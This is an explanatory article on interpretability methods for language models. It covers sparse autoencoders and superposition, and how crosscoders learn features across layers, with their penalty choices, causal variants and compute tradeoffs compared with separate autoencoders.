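# Crosscoders and Feature Classifiers in Language Models

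## What are sparse features, and why might one span several layers?

Language models compute with long lists of numbers, and training rather than a programmer determines what those numbers represent. Mechanistic interpretability studies how these numbers produce a model's behaviour. One of its tools is the sparse dictionary, a large collection of patterns, called features, that researchers learn from a model's internal activity. Only a few features are active at a time. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that covers several layers of a model, or several models, at once. A feature classifier uses the activity of features to detect a class of text or behaviour, such as spam or requests for dangerous instructions.

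### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same throughout the model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention module brings in information from other tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values that the nonlinear function produces are the outputs of the MLP's neurons.

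Each part adds its output to the vector and leaves in place what was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector halfway through the layer, once attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Apply it from the first layer upwards, and the vector after any layer comes out as a plain sum: the token's starting vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and both reasons for looking across layers depend on that.

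Activations are the vectors that a model computes for each token at a given layer, whether in the residual stream or inside an MLP.

### More concepts than neurons

Interpreting activations one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

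Superposition is the best-known explanation. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but when $n$ is large it has room for far more that are almost at right angles. A network could therefore represent many more concepts than it has neurons by using a different direction for each one, though the directions would overlap somewhat.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how two dimensions can represent three concepts. Each concept is assigned an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with the three arrows at 120° to each other. If only the first concept is present, with strength $t$, the activation vector is $t$ times the first arrow. Measuring the vector along the first arrow gives $t$, and measuring it along either of the others gives $-t/2$, which is interference from the overlap. ReLU turns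 the negative values into zero, so the readout is exactly right. But if all three concepts are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, the same as when no concept is present.

So the scheme works when concepts rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues quantify this for an even smaller case, in which two independent on-off concepts share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. The ReLU readout fails only when both are on, which happens with probability $p^2$ if each is on with probability $p$. For concepts that are each present 1% of the time, that is once in 10,000 inputs. The idea is plausible for language because most things a text could be about are absent from most texts.

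Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so finding them does not prove that superposition is the cause. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts are represented by directions at right angles to each other, but rotated by 45° relative to two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the directions do not overlap. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, but it has led to a useful method.

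### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If a model stores concepts in overlapping directions, a researcher trying to recover them has to find both the directions and how strongly each is present on a given token. When there are more directions than dimensions, the same vector can be written as a sum of them in infinitely many ways. Researchers therefore assume sparsity and look for a sum that uses few directions.

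A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do this from a large sample of one layer's activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes the activation vector $x$ and computes an activation for each feature $i$:

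$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i)$$

The second half, the decoder, holds one direction $W^{dec}_i$ for each feature and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of those directions:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training adjusts both sets of weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_i\|$$

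The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the activation of each feature. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty multiplies each activation by $\|W^{dec}_i\|$, the length of the feature's direction. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to match, which would not make the activations any sparser.

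Bricken and colleagues applied an SAE to an MLP with 512 neurons and studied in detail a dictionary of 4,096 features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

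A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe a step of computation. A raw probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained directly on activations with labelled examples of one concept chosen in advance.

### A feature is not the concept on its label

SAE training makes no reference to what features mean. A person or another language model names a feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing a description. One feature in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and even in images, so they named it after the bridge.

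Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. Templeton and colleagues use it both for the units of the dictionary and for the meaningful concepts the model represents. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and causally affects how the concept shows up in behaviour. It is safer to use "feature" for a unit of the learned dictionary and "concept" for the human idea it may stand for, because this leaves whether the two match as a question to be tested.

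The tests went well for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to ten times its observed maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. But features and concepts do not correspond one to one. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest. Some concepts have no feature of their own. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

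### First reason to span layers: one feature built in two places

An SAE describes one layer, so researchers can describe a whole model by training a separate SAE for each layer. This is enough for some purposes, but the model's own organisation may have little to do with the boundaries between layers.

Consider two MLPs in a row, and ignore attention for simplicity. The first reads the residual stream $h$ and adds $\text{MLP}_1(h)$. The second reads $h + \text{MLP}_1(h)$ and adds its own output. If the first MLP's addition makes little difference to what the second one computes, the second term is close to $\text{MLP}_2(h)$, and the total added to the stream is close to

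$$\text{MLP}_1(h) + \text{MLP}_2(h)$$

A single MLP with twice as many neurons would add exactly this. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call such layers "almost parallel branches". They say "almost" because the earlier layer can still influence the later one.

Within a single layer, superposition spreads a concept over many neurons. If two layers work nearly in parallel, a concept can also spread over neurons in both, so neither layer holds all of it. This is called cross-layer superposition. Lindsey and colleagues expect it especially where a model has more layers than a computation has steps, because each step could then happen in more than one layer. Templeton and colleagues had raised the same problem a few months earlier. Training improves a model's predictions and rarely favors keeping a feature in one particular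 layer, so in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, it may hardly matter whether the 17th or the 18th MLP computes something.

A dictionary trained only on the output of the 17th MLP would then capture only part of the feature. The residual stream is a sum, so a few layers later it contains both contributions, and an ordinary SAE trained there can find the whole feature. This was one of Templeton and colleagues' reasons for working on the residual stream. They acknowledge that it only partly solves the problem, since an SAE at any given layer still misses whatever later layers contribute.

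It is harder to tell how common cross-layer superposition is in real models. A feature that grows stronger over several layers may be built by those layers together, but Lindsey and colleagues note that the same growth would appear if one layer produced the whole feature and the next amplified it.

### Second reason: features that stay

The other argument is that a feature can span several layers even if only one layer computes it. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, so the feature can still be present at later layers. The SAE at each of those layers will then learn it again.

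Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a hypothetical example. Features 1 and 2 are present by layer $L$. The MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them, say through a logical "and", to form feature 3. All three features remain in layer $L+4$. With a separate SAE at each of the five layers, the dictionaries contain the following.

| Layer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | SAE features |
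|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | present | present | absent | 2 |
| $L+1$ | present | present | absent | 2 |
| $L+2$ | present | present | forming | 3 |
| $L+3$ | present | present | forming | 3 |
| $L+4$ | present | present | present | 3 |

That makes 13 features, where an ideal crosscoder would have 3. The crosscoder also shrinks the diagram of causes. With separate SAEs, ten arrows run from a feature to its own copy in the next layer (four for feature 1, four for feature 2 and two for feature 3). Only four arrows, two at each of the layers where feature 3 forms, show that features 1 and 2 produce it. The ten arrows between copies obscure the one interesting fact in the example, that feature 3 is "1 and 2".

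*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) likewise criticizes diagrams built from single-layer dictionaries for splitting one signal into several disconnected nodes and making it hard to tell a new feature from one that an earlier layer passed on.

In the example, features 1 and 2 persist across layers, while two layers jointly compute feature 3. These two cases can look alike. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes cross-layer superposition as a few features, active at the same time in several layers, encoding one concept. Five copies of a persistent feature would also fit that description. Merging duplicates is useful in either case, but a merged feature does not by itself show whether several layers helped to compute it.

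### Features as ready-made detectors

A feature that is active when a concept is present and inactive otherwise is already a crude classifier for that concept. Bricken and colleagues measured how well one such feature detects Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, an enrichment of more than 600 times. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and rises to 98% where its activation is above 5. A threshold on the feature's activation would therefore make a respectable detector of Arabic text, even though the SAE was given no labelled examples of Arabic.

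A raw probe requires labelled examples for each new concept. A dictionary is attractive because one round of training supplies thousands or millions of candidate detectors with readable descriptions.

Features also miss some instances of their concept. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature was inactive on the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguishes a detector's specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the detector fires (which statisticians would call precision), from its sensitivity, the chance that the detector fires when the concept is present. Specificity is easier to check, because one can read the texts on which a feature is active. Anthropic checked the sensitivity of three features from Sonnet, named for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions,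 and each was inactive on most of the passages that clearly concerned its subject. Other features were sometimes active where the named one was not, including one that tends to fire very close to the word "brain". A classifier that takes many features as inputs can use these other features too.

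## How does a crosscoder learn features across layers?

A crosscoder gives each feature one activation per token and a separate direction at each layer. One feature can therefore represent a concept that two layers compute together, or one that a single layer computes and later layers pass on. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the design, most of which carries over from the SAE, in an October 2024 research note that they described as preliminary.

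### One activation, many directions

For one token and a set $L$ of layers, let $a^\ell$ be the token's activation vector at layer $\ell$. Residual stream vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so Lindsey and colleagues rescale each layer's activations before training. Without this step, errors at the layers with the longest vectors would dominate the training loss.

The encoder multiplies each layer's vector by that layer's own matrix, adds up the results, and applies ReLU once to the total:

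$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{\ell \in L} W^\ell_{enc}\, a^\ell + b_{enc}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the list of feature activations, with one number $f_i$ for each feature. For feature $i$, the encoder measures the activations at layer $\ell$ along the direction given by row $i$ of $W^\ell_{enc}$, and $b_{enc}$ adds a constant for each feature.

A crosscoder sums the contributions from different layers before applying the ReLU, so evidence that is too weak at any one layer can add up. Suppose a feature's constant is −1 and each of three layers contributes 0.4. The total is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the feature is active. Three separate SAEs with the same constant would each compute 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which the ReLU turns into zero, so none of them would activate. Summing first is therefore useful if a concept really is in cross-layer superposition. A negative contribution from one layer can also cancel a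 positive one from another.

The decoder then rebuilds every layer from the same list $f$, with different weights for each layer:

$$\hat{a}^\ell = W^\ell_{dec}\, f + b^\ell_{dec}$$

Column $i$ of $W^\ell_{dec}$, written $W^\ell_{dec,i}$, is the direction of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$. Its length, or norm, is the size of the feature's contribution to that layer when the feature's activation is 1. If the norm is zero, the feature does not contribute to the layer's reconstruction. The vector $b^\ell_{dec}$ is a constant offset.

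Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

$$\sum_{\ell \in L} \|a^\ell - \hat{a}^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell \in L} \sum_i f_i\, \|W^\ell_{dec,i}\|$$

These are the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty of an SAE, summed over all the layers. If $L$ contains only one layer, all three formulas reduce to those of an SAE.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a crosscoder as a dictionary for long vectors, each made by joining a token's vectors from $n$ layers end to end. If each layer's vector has length $d$, the long vector has length $nd$. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) point out in *fmxcoders* that a crosscoder has as many weights as $n$ SAEs that each have the same number of features as the crosscoder. The long-vector description fits the encoder, the decoder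 and the reconstruction error, but not the penalty that Lindsey and colleagues chose.

### What the penalty rewards

An SAE trained on the long vectors would multiply each activation by the length of the feature's long direction. That length is the square root of the summed squares of the feature's norms at the separate layers. Lindsey and colleagues add up the norms themselves. Leaving out $\lambda$, the two candidate penalties for feature $i$ are

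$$f_i \sum_{\ell \in L} \|W^\ell_{dec,i}\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_i \sqrt{\sum_{\ell \in L} \|W^\ell_{dec,i}\|^2}$$

If a feature has an activation of 1 and norms of 3 and 4 at two layers, the sum of norms gives a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, and the root of summed squares gives √(9 + 16) = 5. Two separate features, one for each layer, both with an activation of 1, would have penalties of 3 and 4 under either rule, for a total of 7. Merging them therefore leaves the penalty unchanged under the sum but lowers it by 2 under the root. This reduction grows with the number of layers. A feature with a norm of 1 at each of 16 layers has a penalty of 16 under the sum and 4 under the root.

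The two rules also penalize small contributions differently. Suppose a feature has a norm of 3 at one layer, and training could extend it to a second layer with a norm of 0.3. The sum adds 0.3 to the penalty, while the root adds √9.09 − 3, or about 0.015. Under the root, features can have a little weight at every layer with almost no added penalty. Under the sum, the extension has to reduce the reconstruction error by enough to offset the added penalty, so many small norms shrink to zero and it becomes easier to see which layers a feature belongs to.

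The sum is better for finding features specific to some layers and for comparing the crosscoder's loss with the total loss of separate SAEs, which apply the same penalty to each layer. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to do both, so they used the sum in all their experiments. For other purposes, they suggest the root may be preferable because it gives a better tradeoff across the whole model between reconstruction error and L0, the number of features active on a token.

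A crosscoder can still merge features across layers under the sum, even though merging doesn't lower the penalty. The dictionary has a fixed number of features, so using one for several layers leaves room for others.

### A fixed budget instead of a penalty

Under both rules, the penalty grows with the activation, which makes activations too low. Consider a single feature with a norm of 1 at one layer, and let $t$ be the activation that would reconstruct the layer exactly. Training looks for the activation $f$ that minimizes $(t - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is $f = t - \lambda/2$. The activation is therefore too low by $\lambda/2$, and a concept with $t$ below $\lambda/2$ gets an activation of zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in a crosscoder that covers two models, where the penalty can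 shrink a feature's direction in one model to zero even though the feature is present there.

A penalty also gives only indirect control over L0. Some dictionaries replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. This avoids the shrinkage, but training still needs a penalty to keep the features sparse. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a JumpReLU dictionary with a penalty designed around a target L0, but the number of active features stalled above the target, at an average of 452. The penalty weakens as L0 approaches the target, and the reconstruction error then outweighs it.

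TopK directly sets the number of active features by keeping the $k$ largest feature activations for each token and setting the rest to zero. Training can then drop the sparsity penalty and minimize the reconstruction error, usually with a small extra term to revive features that are never active. TopK favors merging features across layers, since one feature that covers two layers takes up only one of the $k$ places, instead of the two that separate features would need.

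TopK gives every token the same number of active features, however simple or complicated the token is. BatchTopK instead applies the limit to a whole training batch. If $k$ is 64 and the batch has 100 tokens, it keeps the 6,400 largest values in the batch, so some tokens can have more than 64 active features and others fewer.

A feature with a modest activation can have long decoder directions, so finding the "largest" features means accounting for both, and again requires a choice between sum and root. Minder and colleagues rank features by activation times the sum of their decoder norms, while Zhuo and colleagues use activation times the square root of the sum of the squared norms. With an activation of 1, the feature with norms of 3 and 4 scores 7 by the first rule and 5 by the second. A feature with the same activation and a norm of 5.5 at just one layer scores 5.5 by both, so the two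 rules rank these features in opposite order. Used as a penalty, the sum discourages features that spread over layers more than the root does, but used as a score, it ranks them higher.

BatchTopK also needs a fixed threshold when the dictionary is applied to a single text, because there is no batch to rank against. Zhuo and colleagues tested this on cross-layer transcoders, a relative of the basic crosscoder. They estimated each feature's threshold by taking its smallest selected activation in each training batch and averaging across batches. The average left out batches in which the feature was never selected, so it came from batches where the feature was unusually strong, and the thresholds were too high. The average number of active features fell from 360 in training to 289 in use, and the share of variance left unexplained rose from 27.0% to 29.0%.

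### Which layers a feature reads and writes

In the basic design, every feature reads from every layer and helps reconstruct every layer. Lindsey and colleagues also describe designs that limit which layers a feature reads from, which layers it helps reconstruct, or both.

| Variant | What a feature reads | What it helps to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal (the basic design) | all layers in the set | the same layers |
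| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal, as in a cross-layer transcoder | the residual stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |
| Locally windowed | $K$ neighboring layers | the same $K$ layers |
| Pre/post-MLP | the residual stream before an MLP | that residual stream and the MLP's output |

An "acausal" feature does not follow the order in which a model computes. Layer 3 cannot depend on layer 12, but an acausal feature can use activations from layer 12 to help reconstruct layer 3. This is fine for describing compactly what the layers contain, but poorly suited to explaining how the model got from layer 3 to layer 12, because the feature already contains information from layer 12.

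A weakly causal feature reads a single layer and cannot use information from later layers. It also reconstructs the vector it read, so part of its task is copying. A strictly causal feature predicts only what the model computes after the point where it reads. Barez and colleagues define a causal crosscoder more broadly, letting it read several layers as long as none is later than the layer in question.

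The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is the main strictly causal design. Every layer has its own encoder and its own list of features $f^\ell$, computed from the input to that layer's MLP. Zhuo and colleagues write the prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{dec}\, f^{\ell'}$$

where $W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{dec}$ holds the directions that the features of layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. A feature at layer 1 thus has a direction for every MLP in the model, and a feature at the last layer has only one. For a model with 36 layers that makes 36 encoder matrices and 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 decoder matrices.

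Features in a CLT belong to particular layers, so a designer who uses TopK has to decide how to divide the active features among layers. Zhuo and colleagues compared two options on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with 360 active features per token. The first gives each layer exactly 10, and the second ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the top 360. This shared ranking gave 12 to 14 features to most of layers 10 to 22, which are hard to reconstruct, and fewer than one on average to the last layer, whose output earlier features already help to predict. It improved overall reconstruction only slightly, but it showed how unevenly active features are spread across layers when the number per layer isn't fixed.

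Lindsey and colleagues note that strictly causal designs of this kind cannot capture what attention computes, because a CLT feature reads only one token's vector. One of several workarounds they suggest is to record how strongly the model attends to each earlier token in a given text and hold those amounts fixed, which makes the rest of the attention step linear. This lets researchers use CLTs to trace a computation from feature to feature.

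The locally windowed design is a compromise meant to reduce computation. With $K = 1$ it is a set of separate SAEs, and with $K$ equal to the number of layers it is the basic crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues hoped that an intermediate value would give most of the benefit for much less computation, but they found no such value.

The pre/post-MLP design addresses the narrower question of what a single MLP adds. Unlike a transcoder feature, each feature also helps reconstruct the residual stream that the MLP reads, so it has one decoder direction before the MLP and one after. Lindsey and colleagues compared the norms of the two directions and found three clear groups of features: some that occur only before the MLP, some that occur on both sides, and some that occur only in its output and are apparently new. Because the encoder reads only the activations before the MLP, they could also work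 out which existing features feed a new one. The strength of each link is the dot product of the existing feature's decoder direction and the new feature's encoder direction, multiplied by the existing feature's activation. For example, one new feature is active on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and its inputs are features for the individual words.

The activation vectors in the crosscoder equations can come from different models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) lists crosscoders for model diffing, which cover layers of two separate models, alongside the causal and acausal types.

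### The same direction, or the same data?

Other researchers had tried to describe all layers with one dictionary before crosscoders existed. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, did so for BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. They collected the vectors from all the layers into one pool and looked for a single set of directions that would explain any vector $x$ in it:

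$$x = \Phi \alpha + \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha \geq 0$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the directions, $\alpha$ is a sparse list of activations, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. An optimization procedure, rather than an encoder, finds $\alpha$ separately for each vector.

Since the directions are the same at every layer, researchers can follow a feature through the model by computing its activation at each layer. Yun and colleagues averaged each feature's 1,000 largest activations at every layer and plotted the results. Features for the meaning of single words tended to peak early, while features for phrase and sentence patterns peaked after layer 6. One feature was most active on the word "left". At the input it did not separate the word's senses, but by layer 4 its strongest activations were all on "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". A simple classifier using only this feature's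 activation at layer 4 distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. This is impressive for a feature learned without labels, though the result concerns a single word.

The multi-layer SAE in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson et al.) follows the same plan with an encoder and TopK, but treats the vector from each layer as a separate training example. For 5 tokens and 12 layers, it gets 60 examples, each the length of one layer's vector, while a crosscoder gets 5 examples that are each 12 times as long.

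Lindsey and colleagues describe a crosscoder's features at different layers as the same if they are active on the same data, even if their directions differ. A pooled dictionary instead requires them to have the same direction.

Suppose a model represents a concept along the direction (1, 0) at one layer and (0, 1) at the next. A pooled dictionary needs two features for this concept and doesn't link them, while a crosscoder needs only one feature, with a separate direction for each layer. If the model instead uses (1, 0) for a different, unrelated concept at each layer, the pooled dictionary has a single feature for both, but a crosscoder can keep them apart because the concepts occur on different tokens.

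Crosscoders can make a different mistake, which is to merge two concepts into one feature. This can happen if an early layer represents the word "Paris" and a later one represents "capital of France" on exactly the same tokens, though most people would call these different concepts. Being active on the same data is good evidence that two representations are related, but they aren't necessarily identical.

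How much this matters in practice depends on whether a feature's direction changes across layers. In a crosscoder for an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most features' directions were much more similar from layer to layer than expected by chance, but still changed substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong.

The multi-layer SAE gives indirect support. Lawson and colleagues expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream preserves information. Over millions of tokens in the Pythia family of open models, features were active at many different layers, but on any single token a feature was usually active at just one. Its spread over layers on one token was only about 1% to 10% of its spread over many tokens. Drift would explain this, because a feature stops activating when its concept turns away from the dictionary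 direction, even if the concept is still there. But the results changed little when Lawson and colleagues first translated each layer's vectors into something closer to the final layer's format, using linear maps that other researchers had fitted to the model's predictions. Either drift is not the whole explanation, or those maps do not undo it.

Lawson and colleagues first tried the long-vector approach, then abandoned it. A single activation for all layers makes it impossible to plot how a feature's strength changes across layers, and computing that activation requires running every layer. They also doubted that it makes sense to encode an early layer, which mostly reflects the token itself, together with a late one that reflects much of the surrounding text. The first objection is only partly right for crosscoders. The norms of a feature's directions show at which layers it is strong,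 but they are averages over the training data, so they can't show that a concept appeared at layer 5 on one token and at layer 9 on another.

### Routing, matching and predicting

A pooled dictionary still has to process every layer's vector. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes RouteSAE, which picks one layer for each token. RouteSAE adds up the token's vectors from all the candidate layers and multiplies the total by a small matrix to get a score for each layer. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The vector from the most probable layer is multiplied by that layer's probability and passed to a single TopK SAE that all layers share. Multiplying by the probability lets training adjust the scores, which would not be possible if RouteSAE only picked the layer with the largest score.

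This takes far less computation than a separate encoder and decoder for each layer, but RouteSAE describes only the chosen layer. It also keeps the assumption that each feature has one fixed direction. Shi and colleagues object to crosscoders partly on the grounds that one cannot adjust a feature at a particular layer to change the model's behaviour. That seems too strong, because a crosscoder feature has a known direction at every layer, and a researcher could add that direction at one layer only. However, the feature does not have a separate activation for each layer.

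Another approach is to leave the SAEs separate and look for correspondences afterwards. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, pair each feature at layer $A$ with exactly one feature at layer $B$. They choose the pairing $\pi$ that makes the total squared distance between the weights as small as possible. For the decoder weights this is

$$\min_\pi \sum_i \|W^A_{dec,i} - W^B_{dec,\pi(i)}\|^2$$

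The method uses only the weights, not text. Before matching features, it corrects for the growth of activations through the model. The SAEs use JumpReLU, whose thresholds rise as activations grow, so the method multiplies each decoder direction by its feature's threshold and divides the feature's encoder weights by the same number. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the lengths of the directions reflect the scale of the layer.

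In tests on Gemma 2, an open model from Google, a language model compared the written descriptions of matched features. It judged almost none to have the same meaning in the early layers, and many more after layer 10. From there, similarity faded gradually and remained noticeable for about five layers. Some of the early failure may come from the SAEs rather than the model. The number of active features varied widely between the early dictionaries, and matching improved when Balagansky and colleagues chose dictionaries with similar numbers. One-to-one pairing also has to give every feature a partner, even those with no real counterpart. A crosscoder groups features during training. Lindsey and colleagues also considered grouping SAE features after the SAEs were trained, by how similarly the features activate, but expected the randomness in SAE training to make this difficult.

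In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) give each layer its own encoder and decoder but train them to predict the next layer. They worry that sharing weights between layers prevents a dictionary from capturing what is particular to each layer. They first train each layer's dictionary to predict the next layer's activation vector, using 64 active features. Then they train again with 32 active features, working backwards from the last layer. At each step they decode the current layer's features into a predicted vector, pass it through the next layer's encoder, and train the current layer so that the resulting features match the next layer's actual features. A feature's counterpart is therefore whatever it helps to predict one layer later, which need not have the same direction or be active on exactly the same tokens. The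 method produces closer correspondence between neighboring layers than the alternatives they tried. Because correspondence is close to what they trained for, they treat this result as a check that training worked, not as evidence that the features are interpretable.

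## What does a crosscoder gain over separate autoencoders, and at what cost?

One crosscoder feature can replace several copies of the same feature in separate SAEs, but it takes more compute to train than an SAE feature because it has encoder and decoder weights for every layer. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on the residual stream of an 18-layer language model. They trained acausal crosscoders on all 18 layers at once and sets of 18 SAEs, one per layer. Which approach did better depended on what they held equal and what they measured.

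### Equal features or equal compute

A crosscoder with $F$ features has as many weights as 18 SAEs with $F$ features each. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is roughly proportional per token of text to the number of weights. Training the crosscoder therefore takes about as much compute as training all 18 SAEs on the same text, but it produces only $F$ features instead of $18F$.

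With $F$ = 18,000, the possible comparisons look like this:

| Dictionary | Total features | Relative compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| One crosscoder with 18,000 features | 18,000 | 18 |
| 18 SAEs with 18,000 features each | 324,000 | 18 |
| 18 SAEs with 1,000 features each | 18,000 | 1 |

With the same total number of features, the crosscoder uses 18 times as much compute per token as the SAEs, while matching compute gives the SAEs 18 times as many features. Neither comparison is neutral, and Lindsey and colleagues made both. They varied the number of features and the length of training, and picked the best dictionary size for each compute budget. They kept the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ fixed and compared the crosscoders and SAEs on training loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty, summed over layers).

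The crosscoders had a substantially lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the layers contain a good deal of redundant structure, which the crosscoder represents with shared features.

The SAEs reached a lower loss for the same training compute, and at large budgets a crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to match them. That difference is fairly small given that each crosscoder feature takes 18 times as much compute as an SAE feature, but separate SAEs are the better choice for someone who only wants a low loss.

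### Why the crosscoder looks better on the whole model

The crosscoder's advantage was largest when they compared it with the SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 for the whole model, instead of using the training loss. For the SAEs, this L0 is the number of active features summed over all 18 dictionaries, while for the crosscoder it is just the number of features active on the token. They describe the crosscoder's benefit on this measure as "dramatic".

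Merging copies of a feature across layers can lower the whole-model L0 without lowering the sparsity penalty. Suppose that 10 concepts are present on a token, each at all 18 layers, and that every feature has an activation of 1 and a decoder norm of 1 at each layer where it is present. The SAEs have 10 active features per layer, or 180 in all, while the crosscoder has 10. The crosscoder's L0 is 18 times lower, but the sparsity penalty is 180 for both.

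The training loss measures how efficiently a dictionary describes each layer separately. Whole-model L0 measures how many features a person would have to look at to account for everything the model represents on a token. Whole-model L0 may be the more important measure for someone trying to follow a computation from start to finish, but it is of little use to someone who monitors one layer.

However, L0 falls by the same amount whether a crosscoder merges two copies of one concept or two different concepts that occur together. A lower L0 is therefore an improvement only if the merged features still make sense. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this systematically, but their impression was that crosscoder features were about as interpretable as SAE features, and that a feature peaking at a given layer resembled those of an SAE trained on that layer. The experiment also covers only one model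 and one sparsity coefficient.

### Cheaper designs

A locally windowed crosscoder gives each feature weights across a span of $K$ layers instead of all 18, which would be enough if most features lived in a narrow band of layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that the loss changed almost linearly between separate SAEs ($K = 1$) and the global crosscoder ($K = 18$). If bands of three or four layers were typical, the loss would have fallen quickly as $K$ rose to 3 or 4 and then leveled off. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller global one with the same compute, so narrowing the window was no better than training fewer features.

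The weakly causal design needed a dictionary 3 to 4 times as large as the global crosscoder's to perform as well. But for a given amount of compute, it performed slightly better than the global crosscoder and slightly worse than separate SAEs.

The number of weights per feature explains why these results are consistent. In an 18-layer model, a weakly causal feature has encoder weights for one layer and, if the features are spread evenly over the layers, decoder weights for 9.5 layers on average. That is 10.5 weight vectors, compared with 36 for a global feature (18 in the encoder and 18 in the decoder). The same compute can therefore train about 3.4 times as many weakly causal features, which roughly cancels their disadvantage per feature.

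The decoder holds about 90% of a weakly causal feature's weights, so it is the main place to save compute. It only has to add up the directions of active features, but an ordinary implementation multiplies by the whole matrix, including the thousands of features whose activation is zero. Sparse kernels, software that skips those inactive features, would greatly reduce the decoder's computation. Lindsey and colleagues had not used them for these measurements, but thought they might allow weakly causal crosscoders to beat separate SAEs at equal compute.

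### Features that peak, fade and turn

A plot of the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen features, each scaled so that its largest norm was 1, shows how widely features spread over the layers. Most features peaked at one layer and faded on both sides of it. The drop was sometimes sudden but more often gradual, and many features kept a substantial norm across most or all of the model. This explains the windowed result, since there is no width at which a window suddenly contains most of what features do.

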